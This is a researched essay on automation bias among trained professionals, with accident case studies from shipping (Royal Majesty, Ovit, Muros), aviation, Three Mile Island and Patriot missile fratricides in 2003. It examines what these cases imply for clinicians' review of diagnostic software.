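# Automation bias among trained professionals in aviation, process control, shipping and the military, and what it implies for clinicians

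## What automation bias is and which checks professionals must make

Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output of an automated decision aid, or the absence of an alert from it, instead of seeking and weighing other available information. Decision aids are systems that alert a person to a condition, diagnose it or recommend an action. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied pilots with NASA's Ames Research Center, set out the idea in a 1996 book chapter. Researchers have since looked for the bias among air traffic controllers, plant operators, ship's officers, missile crews and doctors.

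Most of these professionals have a duty to check. An airline pilot or a ship's officer holds a licence, takes repeated tests and follows written procedures for comparing one source of information with another. Hospitals that adopt diagnostic software usually rely in a similar way on a doctor to review the output and take responsibility for the decision. If professionals still fail to check an aid after their employers have trained and ordered them to do so, then a doctor's review doesn't guarantee that the aid's errors will be caught, unless something about medicine prevents the same failure. Testing that inference requires defining exactly what counts as a failure to check and which check was required.

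### Two kinds of error

In *Automation Bias*, a simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues define the bias as the errors of omission and commission that people make when they use "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An error therefore counts as automation bias only if it results from this heuristic, or mental shortcut. Someone who follows wrong advice after checking everything they could has made a different kind of mistake.

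An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a writer might send a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker underlined nothing. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence, as when a driver follows the satnav past a no-entry sign into a one-way street.

The driver may have missed the sign, or seen it and trusted the device. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, counts both as commission errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) separates them, calling the bias weak when a person never consults the contrary evidence and strong when a person attends to it and follows the aid anyway. The two cases need different remedies, because an instruction to look at the road signs helps only a driver who was not looking.

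Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its fallibility warrants, so that operators miss its failures or catch them late. An operator who checks a controller once an hour, when its record justifies a check every five minutes, is complacent even if nothing fails that day. Automation bias appears only in decisions made when an alert is missing or advice is wrong. The two overlap heavily in omission errors, and Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that there is no sharp boundary between their weak form of automation bias and complacency.

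*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term more broadly, to mean over-reliance on automated systems in general. One of its examples is the British Post Office, which prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters using evidence from a faulty accounting system. This definition suits a policy paper, but it is too broad for asking whether a trained person skipped a particular check, because it includes cases like this one, where managers, prosecutors and software suppliers all contributed to the outcome.

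### Failures that resemble it

Automation can defeat a skilled person in other ways, and accident reports often mention several of them together.

Mode confusion is not knowing what the system is doing. An autopilot has many modes, such as holding a heading or following a programmed route, and a pilot can believe that one is active when another is. *Safety behaviours* (2019), a training booklet from CASA, Australia's aviation regulator, cites Korean Air Lines flight 007, which in 1983 strayed hundreds of miles off course with its autopilot in the wrong mode before a Soviet fighter shot it down. In such cases the autopilot works as set, but the crew is mistaken about the setting, so pilots must know which mode is active. A recommendation to the FAA, the US Federal Aviation Administration, makes both pilots responsible for knowing the current mode and treats understanding its consequences as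 more important than calling it out. Mode confusion and automation bias can still occur in the same event, as when a wrong mode takes the aircraft off its route and the error grows because the crew doesn't check its position against another source.

Loss of manual skill is a separate problem. CASA warns that pilots who seldom fly by hand may lose the ability, or the confidence, to take over when the automation fails. Its example is the Air France A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. The autopilot disengaged after the airspeed measurements disagreed, and the crew then made inappropriate control inputs and did not recognise the stall. On that account, the crew's difficulty was largely in flying the aircraft without the autopilot, and a pilot who conscientiously verified every display could still fail in that way. Skill still matters to verification, because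 a person who can no longer work out an answer unaided will find it harder to notice a wrong one.

Reliance can also be justified. Nobody has time to verify everything, and an aid that is right far more often than its user deserves a good deal of deference. Jovchevski and colleagues accept relying on a system that reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task they cannot verify, or could not verify in a reasonable time. Their example of unjustified reliance is an imagined loan officer who judges an applicant creditworthy, without much confidence, and then sees an automated score that marks the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few people who, like this applicant, have irregular incomes, but defers to the score because it has usually been right. The aid's record is a good reason to rely on it in general, but a poor one when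 the user has specific grounds for doubt, even if the user is as unsure as this officer.

People may also follow an aid they do not trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many respondents thought that tools for predicting reoffending were not particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so lowered the professional risk of their decisions. More training in the tools' weaknesses would do little to reduce this deference to an institution, since the users already know those weaknesses.

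### The checks in four lines of work

The main aid in an airliner is the alerting system. On many types it appears on EICAS, the engine indication and crew alerting system, a display that announces engine and system faults. Under the FAA's rule (2022), a warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response, a caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and perhaps a later response. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses. Design guidance compiled by the US Department of Transportation (DOT, 2013) limits alerts to abnormal conditions that the crew needs to know about. Pilots therefore have good reason to take the absence of alerts as a sign that nothing is wrong, and they are nearly always right. The crew checks the alerting system by dividing the work. In the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and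 Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), one pilot controls the aircraft's path while the other, the pilot monitoring, watches the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The circular is guidance, not regulation, but airlines base their procedures on such documents. This division protects against a false alert only if the pilot monitoring looks at something other than the alert, such as the engine's own temperature and pressure readings.

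In the control room of a power station or chemical works, an alarm sounds when a measured temperature, pressure, level or flow crosses a set limit. The operator acknowledges it and turns to a written procedure, which typically lists the likely causes, the other readings that would confirm each one, and the actions to take. The most important part of the check is confirmation by a second, physically different measurement. If a tank's level gauge reads steady while flow meters show more liquid entering than leaving, one of the instruments is wrong. Operators must also check indicator lamps against another measurement, because on some panels a lamp for a closed valve shows only that the control system has sent the command to close. In a serious upset, operators may face hundreds of alarms within minutes, so the written procedure also protects them from acting on whichever alarm came first.

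On most large ships, the electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS) has replaced the paper chart. It takes the ship's position from a satellite receiver, draws it on the chart and sounds an alarm if the planned track runs into shallow water or the ship leaves the track. The officer of the watch, who is in charge of navigation and lookout for a given period, must confirm that position without relying on the receiver, using compass bearings of landmarks, radar ranges to the coast or the depth under the keel. A second ECDIS screen fed by the same receiver is not an independent check because it would repeat the receiver's errors. The international collision regulations also require a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other available means, and they forbid assumptions based on scanty information. Independent evidence is often easier to see in shipping than in the other three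 fields, because in clear weather the officer can look out of the window.

Air defence crews have the least time to check, and an incoming missile may leave them only seconds. Their systems track objects by radar and classify each as friend or foe, aircraft or missile, from its speed, height, path and reply, if any, to a coded radio challenge. Before firing, the crew must satisfy rules of engagement, which specify how much identification is enough and who may give the order. Operators can check the classification against known flight corridors, other radars, a radio call to the aircraft or a report from a higher command. The law of armed conflict also requires those who decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The duty to check varies between organisations too. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, with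 Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard one, and describe the Army's practice as biased towards the system and the Navy's towards the human operator. They count Aegis as a case in which distrust of the automation caused the harm, so favouring human judgement does not guarantee safety.

### When an event counts as automation bias

An event is evidence of automation bias when three things hold together:

- the aid was wrong, either in its output or in giving no alert when it should have;
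- information that contradicted it was available to the person;
- the person did not seek that information, or had it and did not use it.

Most of the disputes concern the word "available". After an accident almost any clue looks conspicuous, and if a reading buried three menus deep counts as available, everyone could be blamed for missing something. Jovchevski and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a person with the expertise of the role must be able to reach the evidence without an unreasonable amount of work and, with their best mental effort, recognise it as contradictory. They exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload, and they apply this exclusion to Lavender, an Israeli system that produced lists of targets in Gaza and whose proposals analysts reportedly approved in seconds. To the extent that the analysts had no time to verify the proposals, Jovchevski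 and colleagues attribute the resulting deaths to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias.

This puts responsibility on whoever set the pace of work, which seems right. But it also means that a workplace that leaves no time for checks will, by definition, show no automation bias, however many of the aid's errors go uncaught. Findings about the bias can therefore be compared only if each one reports the workload and the time available.

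An event that appears to meet all three conditions may still not have been caused by the automation. In March 2009, as CASA recounts, a first officer preparing an Emirates A340 for departure from Melbourne typed a weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9 into the electronic device that calculates take-off speeds, and the resulting speed was far too low. None of the four pilots aboard noticed the mistake or the sluggish acceleration, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and struck an antenna array before it slowly climbed away. The output was wrong, the correct weight was known, and nobody made the comparison in time. But a crew using printed tables and the same wrong weight would have got much the same wrong speed, and might also have missed the slow acceleration.

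To demonstrate automation bias, a study must show that the person would have done better without the aid. Alberdi (2009) gives the example of a computer tool that highlights targets on a radar screen. An experienced operator may miss a target that the tool leaves unmarked but would have found it on a plain screen. Skitka tested for this effect by giving 80 undergraduates eight simulated flights on a desktop computer, in which they steered a symbol while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and she told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

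That difference cannot come from general inattention, because both groups faced identical events. The aid also helped overall. On the 88 events when it worked properly, students who had it averaged 83.0 correct responses, against 71.9 for the others, and over all 100 events they averaged about five more. They underrated it, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94. The experiment's design also applies to professionals, but the participants were students doing a simplified task, so their results are no guide to how often professionals fail.

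Commission errors are harder to handle this way. Skitka's aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average, but people without an aid cannot make the same error because they have no instruction to follow. Experimenters can instead give the comparison group a different source of guidance. In a simulated engine fire, Mosier and others compared pilots using a traditional checklist with pilots whose automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Accident investigators cannot make such a comparison because they cannot repeat the event with a second crew and no computer.

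## Accident investigations of aircraft, ships and industrial plants

Accident investigators recover recorded data, test the equipment and question the crew, then compare what the instruments showed with what people did. A detailed report usually lets readers check the three conditions for automation bias: the aid was wrong, contrary information was available, and the operator failed to use it. Several well-known accidents involving automation do not meet all three.

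### The Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people on board. The next night, in clear weather, it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers believed they were. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board published the official account, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, in 1997.

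The ship took its position from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the antenna cable came apart at its connector and the receiver lost the satellite signal. It then switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which estimates the position from the last known point using only heading and speed. The estimate did not account for wind and current pushing the ship sideways. Over the next day and a half, the wind and sea carried the ship west-south-west while the receiver kept supplying positions along the planned track.

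When the receiver lost its satellite position and switched to dead reckoning, the only sound it made was a one-second series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm. Its screen then showed the letters SOL (no satellite position) and DR (dead reckoning). The screen measured about 3 by 3.5 inches and was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer of the watch could spend most of his time. The installer had left the receiver's switch for an external alarm unconnected.

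The autopilot should have caught the fault, but its maker and the receiver's maker had made different assumptions about how the receiver would signal a failure. Raytheon designed the receiver to mark dead-reckoned positions with a code meaning "invalid". STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a failed receiver to send blank or frozen positions, and had not programmed the autopilot to read the code. The autopilot also calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded an alarm if the receiver's position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also on dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed log, so they agreed however far the ship drifted.

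The officers had some reason to expect a more obvious failure. Earlier interruptions of the satellite signal had made the map on the radar screen jump and had usually set off the autopilot's position alarm. On this voyage the map stayed steady and the alarm did not sound.

A second receiver, which used Loran-C radio signals from stations on land, could have exposed the error. Investigators found no sign that this receiver had malfunctioned. Near the American coast the two receivers should have agreed to within about 500 metres. Majesty Cruise Line, the owner, told its officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes, but did not say how or require them to compare the receivers. The master had them plot the position on a paper chart every hour. They copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plot repeated its error. All the watch officers knew what SOL and DR meant, and all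 testified that they had not seen the letters, although they were reading coordinates from the same small screen.

The chief officer also testified that he had compared the receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found their positions about a mile apart. This is hard to accept, because at 19:20 the ship passed a buoy that was probably about 15 miles from the one he took it for, so the two positions must already have been many miles apart. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

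In the last few hours before the grounding, the officers had plainer evidence that the ship was off course. The chief officer was looking for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and at about 18:45 a radar echo appeared at the time, bearing and distance he expected. Sunset glare kept him from seeing the buoy itself. He told the master that the ship had passed it, without mentioning that he had identified it only by radar and the GPS position. The second officer took over at 20:00. Around 20:30 his lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket and are not generally visible from the traffic lanes. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never found the next buoy, but told the master that he had seen it. He later said that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up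 the buoy. Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the officer again took no action. The ship grounded at 22:25. The NTSB says the error went undetected for more than 34 hours, though by its own log times the receiver first lost the satellites about 33 and a half hours before the grounding.

The depth alarm failed as a safeguard because it was still at the harbour setting of zero. The officers normally set it to sound when there were less than 3 metres of water under the keel, and at that setting it might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning.

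This case meets all three conditions for automation bias. The displayed position was wrong, and the officers could have learned the true one from an instrument on the bridge. Their failure to compare the receivers fits the weak form of the bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence. The second officer's conduct fits the strong form, because he had the lookouts' reports and trusted the screen instead. The design of the equipment explains why the position was wrong and why nobody noticed the change on the first afternoon, but it does not explain his conduct in the final two hours, when lookouts were reporting directly to him lights that should not have been there. The master's supervision could not make up for these failures. He visited the bridge and asked about both buoys, but the second officer gave him a false answer, and he checked the ship's progress on the same map and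 plotted positions.

### Two ships on unsafe routes

The chemical tanker Ovit and the cargo ship Muros ran aground even though their positions were known. In each case an officer had drawn the route across a sandbank, and the ship followed it accurately. Both ships used the same model of electronic chart system (ECDIS), the Maris 900, and neither had paper charts.

The ship Ovit was taking vegetable oil from Rotterdam to Italy when it ran onto the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait at 04:34 on 18 September 2013. According to the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014), three officers had the chance to notice beforehand that the planned route crossed the bank. The third officer, who was on his first contract since qualifying, planned the route alone. He scrolled along it on the electronic chart display (ECDIS), zooming in to look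 for dangers, but missed the bank. The master was supposed to assess the plan with his officers before sailing but did not look at it. The chief officer took over the watch at 02:30 without checking what lay ahead.

The ECDIS could compare a route with the chart and list the hazards. For this route, its results page stated that the route was unsafe and included the risk of grounding on the Varne Bank. Lower on the same page were the words "no alarms", which referred to the system's data inputs. When investigators showed the page to Ovit's deck officers, they took those words to mean that there were no hazards along the route. Most of the safeguards that might have warned the chief officer during his watch were also out of action:

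| Safeguard | Condition on the night | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chart scale | A general chart at 1:350,000, although one at 1:45,000 was available | Safety-critical detail missing from the display |
| Safety contour, the depth line separating safe from unsafe water | 30 m, the factory setting; the company's formula gave 13.35 m, which would have selected the 20 m line | The ship often crossed the line in safe water, so crossings meant little |
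| Permitted distance from the planned track | Zero | Repeated alarms of no value |
| Highlighting of dangers ahead | "Never" | Almost certainly disabled the safety contour alarm |
| Audible alarm | No signal to the speaker, possibly since installation | Silence, whatever the danger |
| Echo sounder | No alarm depth | No warning of shallow water |

A pattern of bars across the electronic chart display (ECDIS) showed that important detail might be missing at that scale, but the chief officer did not recognise what it meant. In a simulator reconstruction by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, the ECDIS raised a grounding alarm at 04:27, seven minutes before the ship stopped. On the real bridge any such alarm would have been silent, but a photograph taken while the ship was aground shows the alert on the screen.

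Lit buoys also marked the east and west sides of the bank, and the reconstruction showed that the officer and his lookout could have seen them 25 minutes before the grounding. The ship passed close to a light float at about 04:17. The lookout, a cadet, noticed flashing white lights ahead but did not identify or report them. An alarm sounded at Dover Coastguard at 04:11 as Ovit approached the bank. An unsupervised trainee selected "authorise" while talking to another ship, which permanently cancelled the alarm, although the procedure was to call the tanker and ask about its intentions.

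After the ship stopped, the chief officer took 19 minutes to realise it was aground. An engineering alarm sounded at 04:37, and he concluded that the engines had failed. When the coastguard suggested at 04:49 that the ship might be on the Varne Bank, he reported an engine breakdown and said there was about 10 metres of water under the keel. He saw the shallow water around the ship only when he zoomed in on the chart at about 04:53.

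Ovit is only partly a case of automation bias. The ECDIS had the correct position and could have identified the danger if the officers had set it up properly and used its route check. It failed to warn them mostly because of settings they had chosen or left unchanged and a speaker fault they knew about but had not reported. But the chief officer's watchkeeping does fit the definition of automation bias. He compared the ship's symbol with the planned line and was satisfied when they agreed, although the buoys would have shown him that the line was unsafe. If he had examined the route, a paper chart at a suitable scale might have made the error more obvious, because the pencil line would have run straight across the bank.

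Training had not prevented this. The master and all the deck officers had taken a general ECDIS course and another on this model, but the master had been embarrassed to ask questions in front of junior officers and had learned little. Ten days before the grounding, an industry inspector had boarded the ship, noted the officers' training certificates and described the passage plan as well prepared.

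Muros ran aground on Haisborough Sand, off the east coast of England, at 02:48 on 3 December 2016. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Muros* (2017) traces the error to a change of plan at the start of the watch. At 23:50 the master asked the second officer to alter the route to pass through a different traffic scheme, and he left the bridge soon afterwards. She dragged several points on the route to the west and scanned the result. The new route seemed to pass close to a shoal called Cross Sand, so she zoomed in and found that the route was more than a mile clear. It looked similarly close to Haisborough Sand, but she assumed a similar margin there without zooming in.

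When the second officer saved the route, the ECDIS checked it automatically and displayed many potential hazards, including those over Haisborough Sand. She knew the check covered the voyage from berth to berth and assumed most of the warnings concerned the harbour approaches, so she closed the window. The company required the master to approve every voyage plan, but he never saw this one. The ship followed it for less than three hours. The echo sounder was off, the crew had disabled the ECDIS alarms, and the second officer took no action when the ship crossed the 10-metre safety contour. At 02:20 she noticed a loss of speed but did not find the reason. MAIB thought she might have fallen asleep at times during the watch.

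The Muros accident was mainly a failure of set-up and supervision. The ECDIS warned of the danger before the ship altered course, but the officer dismissed the warning because it came among many that she thought irrelevant, which is close to the opposite of accepting a computer's output without question. She later relied on the display to monitor the ship's progress, but the crew had disabled the alarms, and an officer cannot choose one source of information over another while asleep.

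The cargo ship CFL Performer had run aground on the same sandbank in 2008, after its chief officer adjusted a route on the ECDIS and the master did not check it. None of its officers had any ECDIS training, whereas all of Muros's officers had taken the general course and the one for their own model. Two accidents are too few to measure the effect of training, but they show that trained officers can make the same omission as untrained ones. MAIB has suggested that the systems are partly at fault because they were built to satisfy regulations with too little attention to their users, and it began a study with its Danish counterpart of how officers use them in practice.

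An electronic chart can also contribute to an accident when everything on it is correct. In a cruise ship grounding on which Australian investigators reported in 2026, the chart distracted the officer rather than misled him, so the case does not meet the condition that the aid was wrong. Comparing the displayed position with a second source would have saved the Royal Majesty, but it would have done little to help an officer who was distracted.

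### Airliners

In its Royal Majesty report, the NTSB compared the ship's officers with airline pilots who failed to monitor their flight instruments during automated flight. One of its examples was China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific on 19 February 1985 when its outer right engine lost power. The crew left the autopilot engaged while they tried to restore power.

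The aircraft had less thrust on the right, so it tended to turn and roll that way. A pilot flying by hand would normally correct this with left rudder. The autopilot could not move the rudder in that mode, so it held the wings level using only the control surfaces on the wings, which it had to move further as the aircraft slowed. The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed. The attitude indicator and the position of the control wheel would have shown him that the autopilot was nearing the limit of what it could correct. When he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell about 30,000 feet before he recovered. Two people were seriously injured.

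The NTSB's 1986 report on the accident attributed the loss of control to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Under the narrower definition, this was more automation complacency than automation bias, because the autopilot gave the captain no wrong diagnosis or advice. It worked within its limits, but this hid how close the aircraft was to leaving them, and the captain did not watch the instruments closely enough to notice.

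The crash of a Northwest Airlines jet on take-off from Detroit in August 1987, which killed 156 people, is closer to an omission error. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. A warning should have sounded, but the warning system had no electrical power. The pilots could have checked the settings directly, as the taxi checklist required. In 1988 the NTSB concluded that the cause was their failure to use that checklist. In 1997 it cited the accident as a case where the crew had apparently relied on the warning system instead of checking for themselves. The NTSB was drawing on Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry, who had warned in 1980 that people may come to treat a backup warning as their main source of information.

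The Detroit accident appears to meet all three conditions: the warning was absent, the true settings were available, and nobody checked them. It is much less certain that the warning system caused the omission, because pilots can also forget a checklist in an aircraft without such a system, and neither pilot survived to explain what happened.

In a more recent example, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three of the 307 people aboard died. During the approach the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode unsuitable for the descent and then pulled the thrust levers back to idle. As a result the automatic throttle stopped controlling the airspeed, but the crew expected it to maintain the speed they had set. The speed fell more than 30 knots below the target. The instruments in front of the pilots showed the airspeed, and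 the airline's procedures required them to abandon the landing if the approach was not stable by 500 feet. They did not begin to climb away until they were below 100 feet.

In its 2014 report, the NTSB attributed the poor monitoring of airspeed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It also criticised the complexity of the automatic systems and how Boeing and Asiana had explained them to pilots. The throttle was behaving as designed, so the crew's mistaken belief about it was mode confusion. Noticing the falling speed would have corrected that belief, and their failure to notice it was complacency, in the sense of insufficient monitoring. Calling the whole event automation bias would hide the difference between these two errors.

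### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, involved an indicator lamp, a much simpler device than an autopilot. After a fault stopped the normal flow of water to the steam generators, the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. The valve's lamp in the control room went out because the electrical signal holding the valve open had ended. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it continued to release cooling water. It stayed open for about two hours and twenty minutes, and the reactor core was severely damaged.

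A presidential commission under John Kemeny reconstructed the operators' decisions in its 1979 report. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, and the tank that collected the escaping water was filling and heating up. One written procedure treated a pipe temperature of 200 degrees Fahrenheit as a sign of an open valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285. The operators looked at the temperature but discounted it because the valve, or another one nearby, had been leaking before the accident and the pipe normally ran hot. The gauges for the collecting tank were on the back of the control panel, and more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. A supervisor arriving for the next shift eventually realised what the readings meant and had a second valve closed to stop the leak.

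The main fault here was the interface design. The lamp correctly showed the state of the electrical signal, but operators needed to know the position of the valve, and nothing on the panel showed that directly. Some of their conduct also resembles the strong form of automation bias, because they discounted a contrary reading, though their experience of that particular pipe gave them a reason to. The number of alarms may excuse much of their confusion in the opening minutes, but less of it over the following two hours. A duty to consult another measurement would not have been enough by itself, since the operators had consulted one and had learned to expect it to be abnormal.

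### Limits of accident reports

Hindsight affects some of the investigators' judgements more than others. MAIB called it "astonishing" that Ovit's master had not checked the route, and it is easy to agree, because the check was a normal part of his job. The Royal Majesty's chief officer, who misidentified a buoy on radar, is harder to judge. The echo appeared when and where he expected it, and the GPS position supported his identification. He should still have tried to confirm it, but readers who know it was the wrong buoy will probably overestimate how suspicious it looked at the time.

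The NTSB allowed for this once. At 20:42 a fishing vessel tried to radio a cruise ship near the Royal Majesty's actual position. The second officer would have thought he was about 17 miles from there. Given that belief, the NTSB considered it reasonable for him not to respond, since the message was not urgent and came amid a conversation in Portuguese. The same belief did not excuse his response to the red lights, because his lookouts had reported them to him and he could have compared them with the chart. The distinction seems fair, but it depends on a judgement about what an attentive officer would have noticed, and another investigator might judge differently.

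Much of the evidence about what people were paying attention to comes from their own testimony, when their careers are at risk. The Royal Majesty's chief officer said he had compared the two receivers, but the ship's movements make this implausible. Recorders show where a ship went and which settings were in use, but not whether the officer looked at a gauge. Investigators could not establish whether the second officer of the Muros was awake throughout. On the Ovit, part of the electronic record was also missing, because the logbook recording was off and investigators could recover almost none of the ship's track from the ECDIS.

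The cause that investigators name also depends on the theories they know. The NTSB cited work by Mosier and Skitka on automation and decision-making to explain the conduct of the Royal Majesty's officers. The accident illustrates their theory well, but the official diagnosis does not independently confirm it, because the investigators used the theory to reach the diagnosis. Similarly, the Detroit crash was described as a missed checklist in 1988 and as reliance on a warning system by 1997, though the facts about the flaps, the silent warning and the unread checklist had not changed. Some researchers object to complacency as an explanation on similar grounds, because investigators can infer it from the failure it is meant to explain.

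The reports also do not measure how much each cause contributed. British regulations direct MAIB to prevent future accidents, so it needs to identify everything worth correcting. NTSB's statement of probable cause for the Royal Majesty lists over-reliance on automation, poor training, deficient equipment and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. It does not show whether better training alone would have kept the ship off the shoal. A ship can also run aground without anyone trusting a faulty aid. In 2006 the bulk carrier Lowlands Maine altered course to regain its planned track, on a heading that led towards the Varne Bank. The next officer on watch fixed the position and saw that the ship was back on its track, but he did not return to the original heading, and the ship ran onto the bank.

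The most serious limit of accident investigations is selection, because a crew that compares its receivers, finds a fault and changes course doesn't produce an accident report. The Royal Majesty had used GPS as its normal source of position for about three years before the grounding, and its officers had noticed and dealt with earlier interruptions of the signal. Those successes are on record only because investigators later asked about the equipment. Nobody counted them, and most had triggered an alarm, so they are weak evidence of how often officers would notice a silent fault. Ovit had passed through the Dover Strait three times in the three months before it grounded, but MAIB's account doesn't describe how the ship's officers checked those routes.

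Accident reports can show that licensed, experienced professionals sometimes omit an available check that they had a duty to make. They cannot show how often this happens, because that would require knowing how many wrong outputs or missing alerts crews encountered, including those they caught in time, and investigators who start from an accident cannot count these.

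## Military air defence and naval cases

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The crews had to identify a target before firing, and in both cases the system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. The later inquiries examined the crews' training, equipment and orders as well as their actions, so they give more evidence than most accident reports about why trained operators accepted a wrong classification.

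### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado and killed its pilot and navigator. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning to base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their system classified each object by comparing its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. The descending Tornado met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming directly towards them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the classification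 and the aircraft's destruction, including the missile's flight.

The main check available was IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. The battery challenged the Tornado and received no reply. Ground staff had tested the aircraft's encrypted IFF before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any challenge during the mission. The IFF probably had a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have prevented both kinds of reply.

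The crew also had little chance to consult anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the system would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had not concentrated on identifying false alarms. The board found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence.

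This event only partly meets the conditions for automation bias. The system was wrong, but there was no IFF reply, which would have been the most useful evidence against its classification. The crew did check for a reply, and the lack of one agreed with the classification. However, the system had already used the missing reply in classifying the aircraft, so the check added no independent confirmation. A crew that understood this might have given the missing reply less weight, but they would still have had to hold their fire while a possible missile approached.

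### The F/A-18

Patriot can run in two modes. In semi-automatic mode it identifies a threat and waits for an operator to authorise firing. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) reports in *Patriot Wars* that after the loss of the Tornado, batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted a second look before the system fired.

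On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. According to Hawley, Patriot reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He intended only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on one of the F/A-18s, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush. That part of the event was mode confusion, made possible by the arrangement meant to give people a second look.

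*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports a different account from US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command centre, which recorded it as one. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front line, made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched. In this account, the operators misidentified the aircraft itself, and people deliberately gave the order to fire.

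The two accounts can be partly reconciled. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) explains that when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. If this happened near Karbala, the two batteries' agreement was weak evidence of a real missile, because it came from a shared fault. The Royal Majesty's autopilot had agreed with its GPS receiver for a similar reason. But the accounts still differ on who ordered the launch, which affects whether this was automation bias. In Central Command's version, people accepted a wrong classification, while in Hawley's the officer had not yet decided to fire.

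American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the campaign: nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft. The friendly aircraft were an alarming 18 per cent of the targets, but this isn't a rate of automation bias because it excludes any wrong classifications on which crews declined to fire. Ding recounts that, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar also locked on to a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, causing no casualties.

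### Hawley's explanation

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then chief of the Army's air defence branch, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the records, interviewing people and observing training and operations. In *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an Armed Forces Journal article, he gives the team's two main explanations. Designers had automated whatever they could without considering what this would leave for people to do, and crews then relied too much on the automation. He calls this over-reliance automation bias, but traces it to earlier decisions by engineers, trainers and commanders.

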